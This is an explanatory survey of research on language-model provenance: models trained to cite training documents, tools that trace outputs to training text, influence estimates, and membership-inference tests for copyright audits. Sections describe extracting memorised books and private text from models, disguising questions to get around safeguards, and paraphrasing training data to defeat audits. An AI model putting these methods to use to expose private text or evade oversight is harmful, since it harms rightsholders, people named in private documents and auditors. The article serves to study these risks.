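# Language models that reveal their sources: copyright audits and the exposure of private text

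## What provenance is, who wants it and who fears it

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it to do this on a very large body of existing text. Provenance is information about which documents were used in that training, or which of them contributed to a given output. Most models provide no reliable information about either. Some researchers have trained models to name their sources, and others have built external tools that look for them.

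*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, gave each document a code, and trained a small model on the text and codes together. In one example, the question is where Lora Johnston works, and the answer is "Microsoft Teams" followed by the code bro-goo-aus-joh, which identifies the only document that contains this fact.

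Suppose that document was a profile in a trade magazine. The publisher may have suspected for years that the developer had copied its archive, and it now has output that points to one of its own articles. If the document was instead an internal memo that a company never published, any user can learn from the same output that the memo exists and that the model's developer had it. Khalifa and colleagues built their codes from the first letters of the surnames in each document, so a reader who knows the staff could work out from the code that the memo also concerns a Brown, a Goodwin and an Austin.

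People want provenance for different purposes. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) mentions copyright audits, investigating misinformation and debugging unsafe behaviour. In a copyright audit, a rightsholder, regulator, court or expert checks whether and how a model used protected works. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) discusses longer-term uses in licensing and in the credit and royalties that creators might claim. People whose unpublished or personal text ended up in the training data have reason to fear provenance, as presumably do developers who would rather not give their opponents evidence in a lawsuit.

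### What training keeps and what it discards

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model whose developers publish all of that data. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the text. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its calculations, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. After training, the model can run on its weights alone, without the documents.

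This procedure doesn't reward the model for keeping track of where a passage came from. If a page's title or address is missing from the text, the model never has to predict it. Developers also pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence to make full use of their chips. Khalifa and colleagues found that this badly damaged citation when the model could look across document boundaries, because it attached one document's code to facts from its neighbours. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *DebugLM* that compressing the data into weights loses the explicit link.

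A language model can state a fact correctly without being able to name its source. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, a commercial model of that year, on questions drawn from scientific papers. It scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, 23% of its citations were correct, probably because a Wikipedia title is usually just the name of the subject, which the model can guess. The comparison with the researchers' own models is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, which had to generate titles freely, while theirs could be restricted to a list of valid titles. But even with that list, a smaller model that had no extra training to connect facts with titles named the right paper only 0.6% of the time.

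Wording sometimes survives where the source's name does not. Memorisation is the storage of training text in a model's weights such that the text can come out again closely or word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it by taking 100 tokens from a book, giving the model the first 50, and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product with one factor for each token:

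p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of reproducing a whole 50-token passage (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted when this chance reached 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models almost never do that well on text they have not memorised.

They moved this window through 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) later reported the recovery of long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. Even when a model reproduces a chapter, the text does not show whether the developer bought the book or took it from a pirate archive.

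### Three ways to show a source

The links under a chatbot's answer usually come from retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a database and gives the pages it finds to the model, which writes an answer that can cite them. These citations don't show what the model was trained on, since a cited page may have been published after training ended. The answer may not come from the cited page either, because a model can ignore the retrieved text and answer from its weights, as Khalifa and colleagues point out.

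In intrinsic source citation, a model cites a training document that supports its answer, using only its weights and no search. The Lora Johnston example is of this kind. This requires source-aware training, in which the model is trained on documents together with their identifiers. An identifier can be a title, a code or any other string that stands for one document. Intrinsic citation can also identify only the dataset behind a response, as in the model that Mo and colleagues trained.

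Intrinsic citations do concern the training data, but part of their authority comes from a constraint on the model's output. Khalifa and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both let the model cite only identifiers from a list of training documents. Any document it cites was therefore in the training data, whether or not it is relevant. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model was asked when Copenhagen's basketball season had its last game in 2023. It correctly answered 19 May but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which does not contain the date. The date was in a document called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen".

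Post-hoc tracing works from the finished answer and doesn't change the model. OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. A sorted index of the whole training set cuts the time to about four and a half seconds per answer. The method requires access to the training set, which developers often keep secret.

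A match shows that the words are in the training data, and little else. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the output or as support for it. In one of their demonstrations, a model writes a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool retrieves a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. The model could have learned those five words from many other texts.

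Other tracing methods try to measure influence directly. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model towards and away from a text it has generated, then measure which training samples the model predicts better or worse. They still call the question of which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

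Commercial descriptions can blur the difference between training data that influenced an output and training data that resembles it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a model with training-data provenance for any passage it generates. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* more carefully describes the same model as tracing its output to "the training data it resembles".

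### Membership, dependence and reproduction

A copyright audit has to answer three questions: whether the work was in the training data (membership), whether a particular output depended on it, and whether that output reproduces protected expression from it. A yes to one does not establish a yes to the others.

Dependence is the hardest to establish, because it concerns a model that nobody has trained. Write D for the training data, d for one document in it, and y for the output. The output depends on d if

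P(y | model trained on D) > P(y | model trained on D without d)

by more than chance variation between training runs would explain. A complete record of the training data settles membership and leaves this open. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that work on tables of data, makes the point that such a record does not reveal how behaviour would change without a given example. Its remedy is to remove examples and train again. That is practical for small models, but it is hard to imagine anyone retraining a large commercial one for every disputed article. And if five hundred news sites reported the same election result, taking out one of them would probably change nothing. All five hundred are members, and the output may depend on no single one.

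Support is easily confused with influence. A document supports an answer if it contains the information in the answer, whether or not the model got it there. Li and colleagues study support and treat influence as a separate, causal question. Even support is hard to test for. To catch methods that only detect similarity, they had to write decoy documents that shared the true source's topic and much of its wording but left out the crucial fact. A supporting document is enough for a reader who wants to check a claim, but a publisher who wants to show that the model got the claim from its article needs evidence of influence.

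Reproduction can occur without membership. For example, a chatbot that retrieves pages may copy from an article published after its training ended. It is also common for a model to use its training text without reproducing it, as when it takes a date from a single article and states it in its own words.

### Expression, facts and secrets

This last case matters because copyright protects expression, the form an author gives to the material, and leaves anyone free to repeat the facts. European press publishers hold a related right with the same limit. That right is now at issue before the EU's highest court in a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November, is non-binding advice to the judges, who have yet to rule.

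The publisher, Like Company, complained that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them in answers. Szpunar treated these as separate acts of copying. He advised the court not to rule on training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles. He added that EU law would generally permit such training under an exception for text and data mining.

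*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the opinion, gives two factors for assessing the chatbot's answers. One is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

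American lawsuits also raise the question of whether the model itself counts as a copy of a work it has memorised, an issue Cooper and colleagues place between training and output. This could matter even if no user ever sees the text.

A citation for a bare fact, such as the date of a basketball game, is therefore not evidence that the answer infringes copyright. It may still help show that the developer copied the cited article to train the model.

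With private text, by contrast, the fact itself usually needs protection, and rewording it still exposes it. Several parties may also have claims on the same page. Suppose a company's memo discusses an employee's illness and the price a supplier has offered. The employee has an interest in the personal data, whoever wrote the memo. The company may have a trade secret in its plans, which lasts only as long as they stay secret. The supplier may have a contract that obliges the company to keep the price confidential. None of them needs to own the copyright to have a claim, and a licence from the copyright owner would not settle their claims.

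Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make personal information in training data easier to find. Huang and colleagues expect a model that cites from its weights to produce more memorised content, possibly including sensitive or proprietary text, and they leave open whether citation makes the privacy risk worse. They used titles to identify documents because models remembered titles better than numbers, but a title such as "Draft terms for the sale of the Leeds plant" would reveal the plan before anyone opened the document.

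## How a model is trained to name its sources

Source-aware training has two stages. The developer first trains the model on documents with their identifiers inserted, then trains it to attach an identifier when it answers a question. Khalifa and colleagues had some success with this method on their documents about invented people. When Huang and colleagues later used real web pages and scientific papers, the simple version of the method almost completely failed, and they had to generate a great deal of extra training text to make it work.

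### Putting identifiers into the text

Khalifa and colleagues started with TinyLlama 1.1B, a small open model already trained on ordinary text, and continued its training on their own 100,000 documents. Each document mixed facts about two to four invented people. The sentences followed templates, so an employer always appeared in the form "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". The documents averaged about four sentences and 57 tokens. Each fact occurred in only one document, so every question had exactly one right source.

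The training task was still to predict the next token, but some of the tokens now belonged to a code. If x̂ᵢ is document i with its code inserted, and θ stands for the model's weights, the training procedure looks for weights that

maximise Σᵢ log P(x̂ᵢ; θ)

This makes the documents and their codes together as probable as possible. The researchers compared four ways of building x̂, including a baseline with no code. For a document with sentences s₁, s₂ and s₃ and code c, the training text looks like this:

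| Strategy | Training text |
| --- | --- |
| No identifier | s₁ s₂ s₃ |
| Identifier at the beginning | c s₁ s₂ s₃ |
| Identifier at the end | s₁ s₂ s₃ c |
| Identifier repeated | s₁ c s₂ c s₃ c |

Putting a single code at the beginning or the end of a document led to poor citations. With the code at the end, the model learns to produce it after the whole document, so it learns P(c | s₁, s₂, s₃), the probability of the code given all three of the document's facts. But a question and its answer normally contain only one of those facts, so citing the document requires P(c | s₂), which the model wasn't trained to estimate. Khalifa and colleagues think this is why repeating the code after every sentence worked much better. A code at the beginning also made the answers themselves worse, perhaps because the model had learned to state facts only after a code, and a user's question doesn't contain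 one.

Repeating the code within a document was not enough on its own. Once the code has appeared after the first sentence, the model can copy it for the rest of the document, so only the first sentence forces it to produce the code from a fact alone. That may be why citation improved only when the researchers trained on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders, so that different facts came first. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

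The researchers blocked attention between documents in the same training sequence so that the model would not connect a code with facts from neighbouring documents. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

Repeating the code increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. The increase was this large because the sentences were only about 14 tokens long, and it would probably be smaller in ordinary prose. Repeating the code also damaged the model's ability to predict normal English more than using it once at the end did, since a string like bro-goo-aus-joh isn't normal English.

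### From memorised codes to citations

The model now had the codes in its training text but no practice in using them to answer questions. Khalifa and colleagues supplied that through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on worked examples. Each example had a question z, the right answer r, and the code c of a document that supports it. The aim was to

maximise Σᵢ [log P(rᵢ | zᵢ; θ) + log P(cᵢ | rᵢ, zᵢ; θ)]

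The first term of the formula rewards the right answer, and the second rewards the right code, given the question and the answer. The model writes its answer first and then produces a code. This matters to anyone who wants to use a citation as evidence, because the formula rewards a correct code just as much if the model learned the fact somewhere else.

The worked examples came from only half of the documents. The researchers tested the model on 20,000 questions about the other half, which it had trained on with their codes but without any worked examples. This is closer to real use, because nobody could write worked examples for every document on the web.

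During the test, the software added a marker after each answer to start an identifier, a code that the model then wrote token by token. Constrained decoding limited the model to the codes of real training documents. At each step, the software blocked every token that would not continue at least one of those codes. After "bro-goo-", for example, the model could only continue towards codes that begin that way. The software followed several promising beginnings at once and produced a ranked list of complete codes.

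The restriction also makes wrong citations harder to spot, because a wrong title from the list looks like any other, while a made-up one would show that the citation was a guess. Khalifa and colleagues' software also added the marker after every answer, so their model could not leave an answer without a source.

With repeated codes, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. Among those correct answers, its first choice of code was right 47.3% of the time. So it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions.

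Surnames can explain only part of this. The letters in the codes narrow the choice, but the corpus contains only 557 surnames, so a typical one occurs in more than 500 documents. When the researchers compared questions about different people with the same surname, the model's ten best codes for one question hardly overlapped with those for the other. Random eight-digit codes, which contain no letters, still reached 39.8%.

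The researchers also got the model to cite sources using a single code at the end of the document. They fine-tuned it to give its answer, write out the rest of the source document from memory, and then give the code. This recreates the conditions under which it learned the code. The model cited reasonably well and lost less of its general language ability than it did with repetition, although each answer took longer to produce. But it also routinely recited its training text, and a publisher or a person named in a private document might object to that more than to the citation.

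Documents with more facts were harder to cite, a bad sign for real documents, which contain far more than four sentences.

### Passive and active indexing

Huang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built a corpus of about 390 million tokens. It contained Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of invented documents created after the models' original training. Each document's title served as its identifier, and a language model wrote new titles where they were missing or duplicated. The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights.

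They first tried a method similar to the earlier one, splitting the documents into chunks of 768 tokens and putting the title at the end of each. They call this passive indexing, because the model has to learn the link between facts and titles by itself. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the model's citations named the right paper. Putting the title after every fact, which had worked for Khalifa and colleagues, gave 2.5%.

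Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of template documents, in which a fact always appears in nearly the same words. A real paper may spread a finding over several paragraphs, and a question about it will probably be worded differently from the paper.

Active indexing uses a language model to generate extra training text that restates the facts in each document and connects them with its title. Some of this text trains in the forward direction, from source to fact. The software picks up to ten people, places or other entities from a document and generates questions that contain both the entity and the title. One example asks how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected with the career described in "Jack Arnold (director)". These questions teach the model being trained to recall a document's contents from its title, which is a risk if the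 document is private.

The backward material goes from fact to source. The software finds related passages in two to four documents and generates a question that requires several of them, along with an answer that gives a title after each claim. One question is how the molecular weight and chemical modification of polypropylene affect its use in composites with clay or plant fibre, and the answer cites three papers.

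Some of the generated text is wrong. In the Jack Arnold example, one answer dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, though the series ran from 1971 to 1973. A model trained on this answer learns the mistake and a source for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may do subtle damage.

After indexing, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 worked examples from each of five question sets. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The first number in each cell is the answer score, and the second is citation precision, the percentage of citations that name a supporting document. The answer scores use different measures for different sources, so they are comparable only within a column.

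| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 19.1 / 20.0 | 11.5 / 5.9 | 65.9 / 0.6 | 24.2 / 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 21.5 / 24.1 | 14.5 / 8.9 | 65.7 / 2.4 | 24.8 / 2.4 |
| Title after every fact | 22.5 / 20.5 | 14.5 / 11.2 | 62.4 / 2.5 | 27.1 / 2.5 |
| Title after documents and sampled parts | 19.8 / 22.0 | 14.3 / 11.2 | 65.8 / 5.2 | 25.8 / 3.6 |
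| Active, forward only | 25.8 / 26.7 | 14.6 / 18.6 | 65.6 / 23.6 | 30.3 / 12.6 |
| Active, backward only | 25.4 / 31.4 | 17.1 / 28.0 | 66.5 / 30.8 | 29.1 / 21.6 |
| Active, both | 27.6 / 30.9 | 17.6 / 29.3 | 66.6 / 32.6 | 31.9 / 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 52.7 / 23.0 | 29.6 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 0.0 | no result |

Active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6% on scientific papers and about tenfold on the invented documents. Precision rose least on Wikipedia, since the model could already produce many of its titles. The backward material helped more than the forward material, as one would expect, because, like a citation, it goes from fact to source.

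Even so, about two-thirds of the citations to scientific papers were wrong by this measure. The measure is a little too strict, because for scientific papers and invented documents it accepts only the document the question came from. When the researchers checked a model trained on the invented documents alone, they found that in 7% of the examples it cited a different document that also supported the answer.

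The answer scores for scientific papers barely changed, from 65.9 without any indexing to 66.6 with full active indexing. The model could evidently answer these questions about equally well before it trained on the papers with their titles, so active indexing mostly gave it sources to cite. A correct citation therefore may not show where the model learned the fact.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may well cite better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of invented references in academic writing, found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest fabrication rates, though they also gave fewer references per answer. But a model that avoids inventing references may still be unable to identify which training document contains a particular fact.

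Among the models with active indexing, citation precision on scientific papers rose with size, from 20.0% for the version of Qwen-2.5 with three billion weights to 34.8% for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, did better than both, at 39.3%.

### Learning or guessing

The model seems to have needed both new wordings of the documents and explicit practice in using their titles. Active indexing gave it about eight times as much text as the original corpus, so Huang and colleagues used the invented documents to test whether any extra training would have helped. More passes over the same text and titles brought no benefit and sometimes made citation worse. Paraphrasing the documents without the practice in using titles also worked less well than active indexing.

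The model could also have been guessing by choosing the title closest in meaning to the question and answer. This might work well because titles usually describe their documents. To test it, the researchers ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by closeness in meaning. Choosing the closest title would have failed in more than 90% of cases, and the right title ranked 208th on average.

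They then divided the questions into four groups by how highly a separate, automatic comparison of meanings ranked the right title. Citation precision was 55.9% in the easiest group, where the right title ranked second on average, and 40.0% in the hardest, where it ranked 761st. A suggestive title helps the model, but most of its success doesn't seem to depend on one. The automatic comparison may have missed clues that the model could use, so some guessing remains possible.

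This model had trained only on the invented documents, which means that its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. The same goes for an experiment that gave the model less and less to work with. The figures show how often its first choice of title was right, as a percentage:

| Training | Full document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and model's own answer |
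| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Passive, more passes | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Active | 95.2 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

The actively trained model named the correct document 95.2% of the time when given the document's full text, and 54.2% of the time when given a question and the model's own answer. Wrong answers probably account for some of the drop, since the model reached 66.4% when given the correct answer.

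With more passes over the passive text, the model learned to name three-quarters of the documents from their full text, but became slightly worse at finding sources for its own answers. Khalifa and colleagues had found much the same problem when they put the code only at the end.

The actively trained model had the right title among its top ten choices for 88.4% of its own answers. A tool that displayed all ten would miss far fewer sources than one that displayed only the first, but at least nine of the documents on each list would not be the source of the question.

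### The cost, and the step to a commercial model

The generated practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original 390 million. Training the seven-billion-weight model with active indexing took 320 GPU hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the text.

To save money on generation, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write a first batch of text and then trained a small model to produce more text of the same kind. Citation precision was lower with the small model's text. In a test with an eight-billion-weight Llama model and the invented documents, it was 25.3%, compared with 30.6% for text from GPT-4.1-mini and 2.6% for passive indexing.

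Further training on a narrow set of documents also made the model worse at other things. Training on the invented documents with active indexing lowered its accuracy on a general trivia test from 56.0% to 50.5%. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it almost as much, to 50.8%, so the titles probably didn't cause the drop.

Both teams worked far below commercial scale. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, about 12,000 times the size of Huang and colleagues' corpus. Scaled up by the same factor, active indexing would add about 32 trillion tokens. The best results might require even more, because citation on the invented documents was still improving when the practice material reached 16 times the original text. The researchers say it is uncertain whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse in a larger model, such as one with 100 billion weights.

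A larger corpus would also contain more documents with similar titles and more copies of the same fact. Khalifa and colleagues avoided the second problem by letting each fact occur only once.

Both teams also started with models that other developers had already trained, and added identifiers only in an additional round of training. The models learned to cite documents from that round, but what they had learned earlier has no identifiers attached. Covering that earlier material would require adding identifiers to the original training data, which neither team tried.

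To limit the downside, Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That makes sense for readers who want to check a fact, but it would be much less useful in a copyright audit, because the developer would choose which documents the model could cite and could leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### Later work and products

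No company appears to have released a model that names individual training documents from its weights alone. Search may be the better product. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison on the invented documents, a good search system led to correct answers 62.2% of the time and a poor one 19.8%, while the model working from its weights was correct 31.9% of the time. Combining the two methods did about as well as search alone when the search was good, and better than either method when it was poor. However, search required about 130 times as much input text per question.

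The closest product is Steerling-8B, which uses a separate index to find training text similar to what it writes. Guide Labs divided the model's training data into about 11 billion chunks and stored a list of 1,024 numbers for each, which roughly represents the chunk's meaning. After the model writes a passage, a small extra network converts the model's internal calculations into the same kind of list. A search then returns the chunks with the most similar lists. The source names come from this index, which takes up 808 gigabytes.

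When the company's researchers searched for chunks taken from the index itself, the right one was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. That is a good result for the search, but it doesn't show whether the chunks influenced the model's output. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents an invitation-only chatbot based on the model, with a panel that displays the most similar training chunks.

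*Prototype Language Models* describes models that are tied more directly to their training data. The model makes each prediction by adding up contributions from a small number of "prototypes", internal patterns that training keeps close to groups of real examples, plus a remainder that the prototypes don't explain. A user can see which prototypes contributed to a word and look up the training text around them. The largest model has 1.6 billion weights. The researchers leave attributing output to whole documents for future work.

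Other recent research trains models to find sources by searching. *ATTRICITE* (2026) introduces a model with four billion weights that uses a search tool to find the paper a human author cited in a given passage. However, search doesn't reliably show when an answer came from the model's weights. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models that were given retrieved passages. The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims they had answered from their weights, even though those passages stated something different.

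Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, argues that a proper citation of training data would list the items that shaped an output and give each a weight. He considers this realistic only for open models with documented training data. Source-aware training has a similar limit. Outsiders can teach an open model to cite documents they supply, as both teams did, but they would need a copy of the model's original training data to attach identifiers to the documents in it.

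## Evidence of training use when the model does not name its sources

Almost no model in use has document identifiers in its weights, so an auditor has to look for other signs of what it learned from. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the words of an answer or try to work out which documents contributed. Most authors who suspect that a developer used their work don't have that data. Like any auditor without it, they can only infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was included, which is much harder.

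### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, the word-matching tool from Liu and colleagues, uses an index called infini-gram, which treats the training data as one long string of tokens. Each token begins a passage that runs to the end of the string. The index lists where each passage starts, with the passages sorted in dictionary order, so those that begin with the same words are next to each other.

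To find the longest match starting at "built" in an answer that contains "built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool looks up everything in the answer from that word onwards. The training data almost certainly doesn't contain all of that text, but the lookup still ends where the text would belong in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring passages must begin with the longest match. A lookup takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list that remains. For an answer of L tokens and a training set of N tokens, the whole search takes time proportional to L log N, whereas comparing every stretch of the answer with the entire training set would take time proportional to L²N.

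Many of the matches are stock phrases. To remove them, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. A document only had to be on the right topic to count as relevant.

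A change of wording defeats this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports results for code with renamed variables and functions. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source. It did better than the rival on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed item. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. The search would presumably miss an article that a model paraphrases for the same reason.

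### Estimating influence

Influence estimates use calculus to approximate how the output would have changed if a given document had been missing, without any retraining. For a document d and an output y, the classic formula is

influence of d on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the document's gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error in predicting the document. The gradient g(y) is the same kind of list for the output. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the output more likely. The formula corrects this comparison using H, a table of how the effects of different weights interact.

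H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with seven billion weights would need an H with 49 quintillion entries. Researchers approximate H, but they still need to process a gradient for every training document. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that would mean 3.2 billion gradients of about 32 billion numbers each. Liu and colleagues consider the classic method intractable for trillions of tokens, and they match words instead, assuming that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential.

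It is also hard to check whether an estimate is right. *TRAK* (2023), an attempt to make attribution work at larger scale, includes a test on fact tracing, the search for training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In the benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. A tracing method then gets credit for finding any abstract that expresses one of those facts, whether or not the model learned the fact from it. If ten abstracts state the same fact and the model learned it from one, the method gets equal credit for all ten.

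### Ranking candidate sources

In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues rank documents by how likely they are to support an answer. To know the right source for each answer, they had three language models write encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and kept 3,537 of the articles. They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion weights, on these articles and several rewritten versions of each. Then they asked the trained models five short questions about each article.

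Paraphrases of an article counted as correct sources, and so did new texts written around the facts in the answers. Decoys that resembled an article but lacked the crucial facts counted as wrong. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often disguise theirs too.

Their best method is a small network that learns to match answers with sources. They trained it on the answers for four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers with a correct source among the ten highest-ranked documents, averaged over the nine models.

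| Form of the question | Best of eleven search methods | Trained ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |

A method that compared only wording almost never found a right source, because a short answer shares very few words with a whole article. On the two largest models, its top ten results included a right source for at most 0.1% of answers. The trained ranker handled paraphrase much better, but it still failed on more than four out of five indirect questions.

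These results come from a favourable setting, in which the list of candidates always contained a correct source and the models had trained on the articles in the list. In a real audit, the ranker would return ten documents even if the answer came from none of them. Li and colleagues leave reliable confidence estimates for each result to future work.

### Membership inference

An auditor without the training data can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether the model trained on a particular text. The test gives the text x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

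if s(x) > τ, count x as a member

The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the text's tokens. Training on a text raises this score, but so does the text's predictability. A press release full of stock phrases will score highly even on a model that was not trained on it. More elaborate tests are designed to correct for this. One compares the score with how much a standard compression program can shrink the text, and another with the score from a second model.

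Even with a good correction, the auditor still needs to know how often an unused text would exceed the threshold. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders have no sound way to find out. They would need copies of the model trained on everything except the disputed text, and retraining a large model costs far too much. Testing the original model on other texts is a poor substitute, because the auditor doesn't know which of them the developer used. Text published after training ended can't have been used, but it also differs in topic and vocabulary, so a test may detect when the text was written rather than whether the model trained on it.

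Rezaei and Liu (2022) found, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that membership inference tests often mistake examples that closely resemble training data for training data itself. They imagined an auditor who uses such a test to persuade a judge that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by demonstrating these errors in court. A newspaper that had rewritten an agency report would have the same trouble proving that the developer trained on its version.

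*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) develops the courtroom scenario further. A prosecutor who can query the model claims that its developer trained it on a suspect text. The developer keeps the training data secret and may have rewritten it before training. The judge can't see the data either, and decides by applying a fixed threshold to the score. Ertan and colleagues argue that such evidence is reliable only if rewording the text without changing its meaning leaves the score about the same.

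To see whether existing tests meet this condition, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion weights, on text from five collections, and fine-tuned fresh copies on paraphrases of that text. In both cases, they ran the tests on the original text, since that is what a prosecutor would have.

A language model wrote three versions of each prose section, and the software kept the one that best preserved the meaning while changing the words. Headings, citations and code stayed as they were. A harsher treatment also removed these, along with names, numbers and dates. The researchers repeated the process with three paraphrasing models and averaged the results.

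Eight of the nine tests query the model. The ninth uses only the vocabulary of the texts and serves as a control, because it would do well if members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to training. It did little better than guessing, so the other tests were probably detecting effects of training.

The table shows the results for light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The three numbers in each cell are for training on the original text, the paraphrases and the harsher version. AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the percentage of members that the best test found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

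| Collection | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, best test | Members found by the best test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.84 / 0.69 / 0.63 | 20.0 / 7.7 / 1.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 / 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.90 / 0.75 / 0.57 | 16.4 / 7.3 / 2.0 |
| Web pages | 0.67 / 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.68 / 0.57 | 18.5 / 3.4 / 1.5 |
| Hacker News | 0.69 / 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.58 | 12.2 / 3.2 / 1.6 |
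| PubMed | 0.66 / 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.62 | 19.0 / 7.2 / 5.8 |

Paraphrasing made the tests much less effective, but they were weak even on the original text. The best test missed at least 80% of the texts used in training, and the average test missed about 95%. If an auditor applied the average test to 1,000 articles that the developer had used and 1,000 that it had not, the test would flag about 50 used articles and 10 unused ones, so about one accusation in six would be false.

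The conditions also made training use easier to show, since the model was trained on a small set of texts in three passes. Ertan and colleagues note that membership inference largely fails on the original training data of large models, which are typically trained on each text only once.

The signal was stronger when the researchers adjusted all the model's weights, and AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after paraphrasing. They argue that a judge still couldn't set a stable threshold, because paraphrasing shifts the scores. For future work, they suggest that a prosecutor might do better by testing many paraphrases of the disputed text and combining the results.

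The developer seems to lose little by paraphrasing. When language models judged the answers, the average score was 49.5 for models fine-tuned on the originals and 52.8 for models fine-tuned on paraphrases. But the model scored 47.8 without fine-tuning, so these scores are a rather insensitive measure of what it learned from either.

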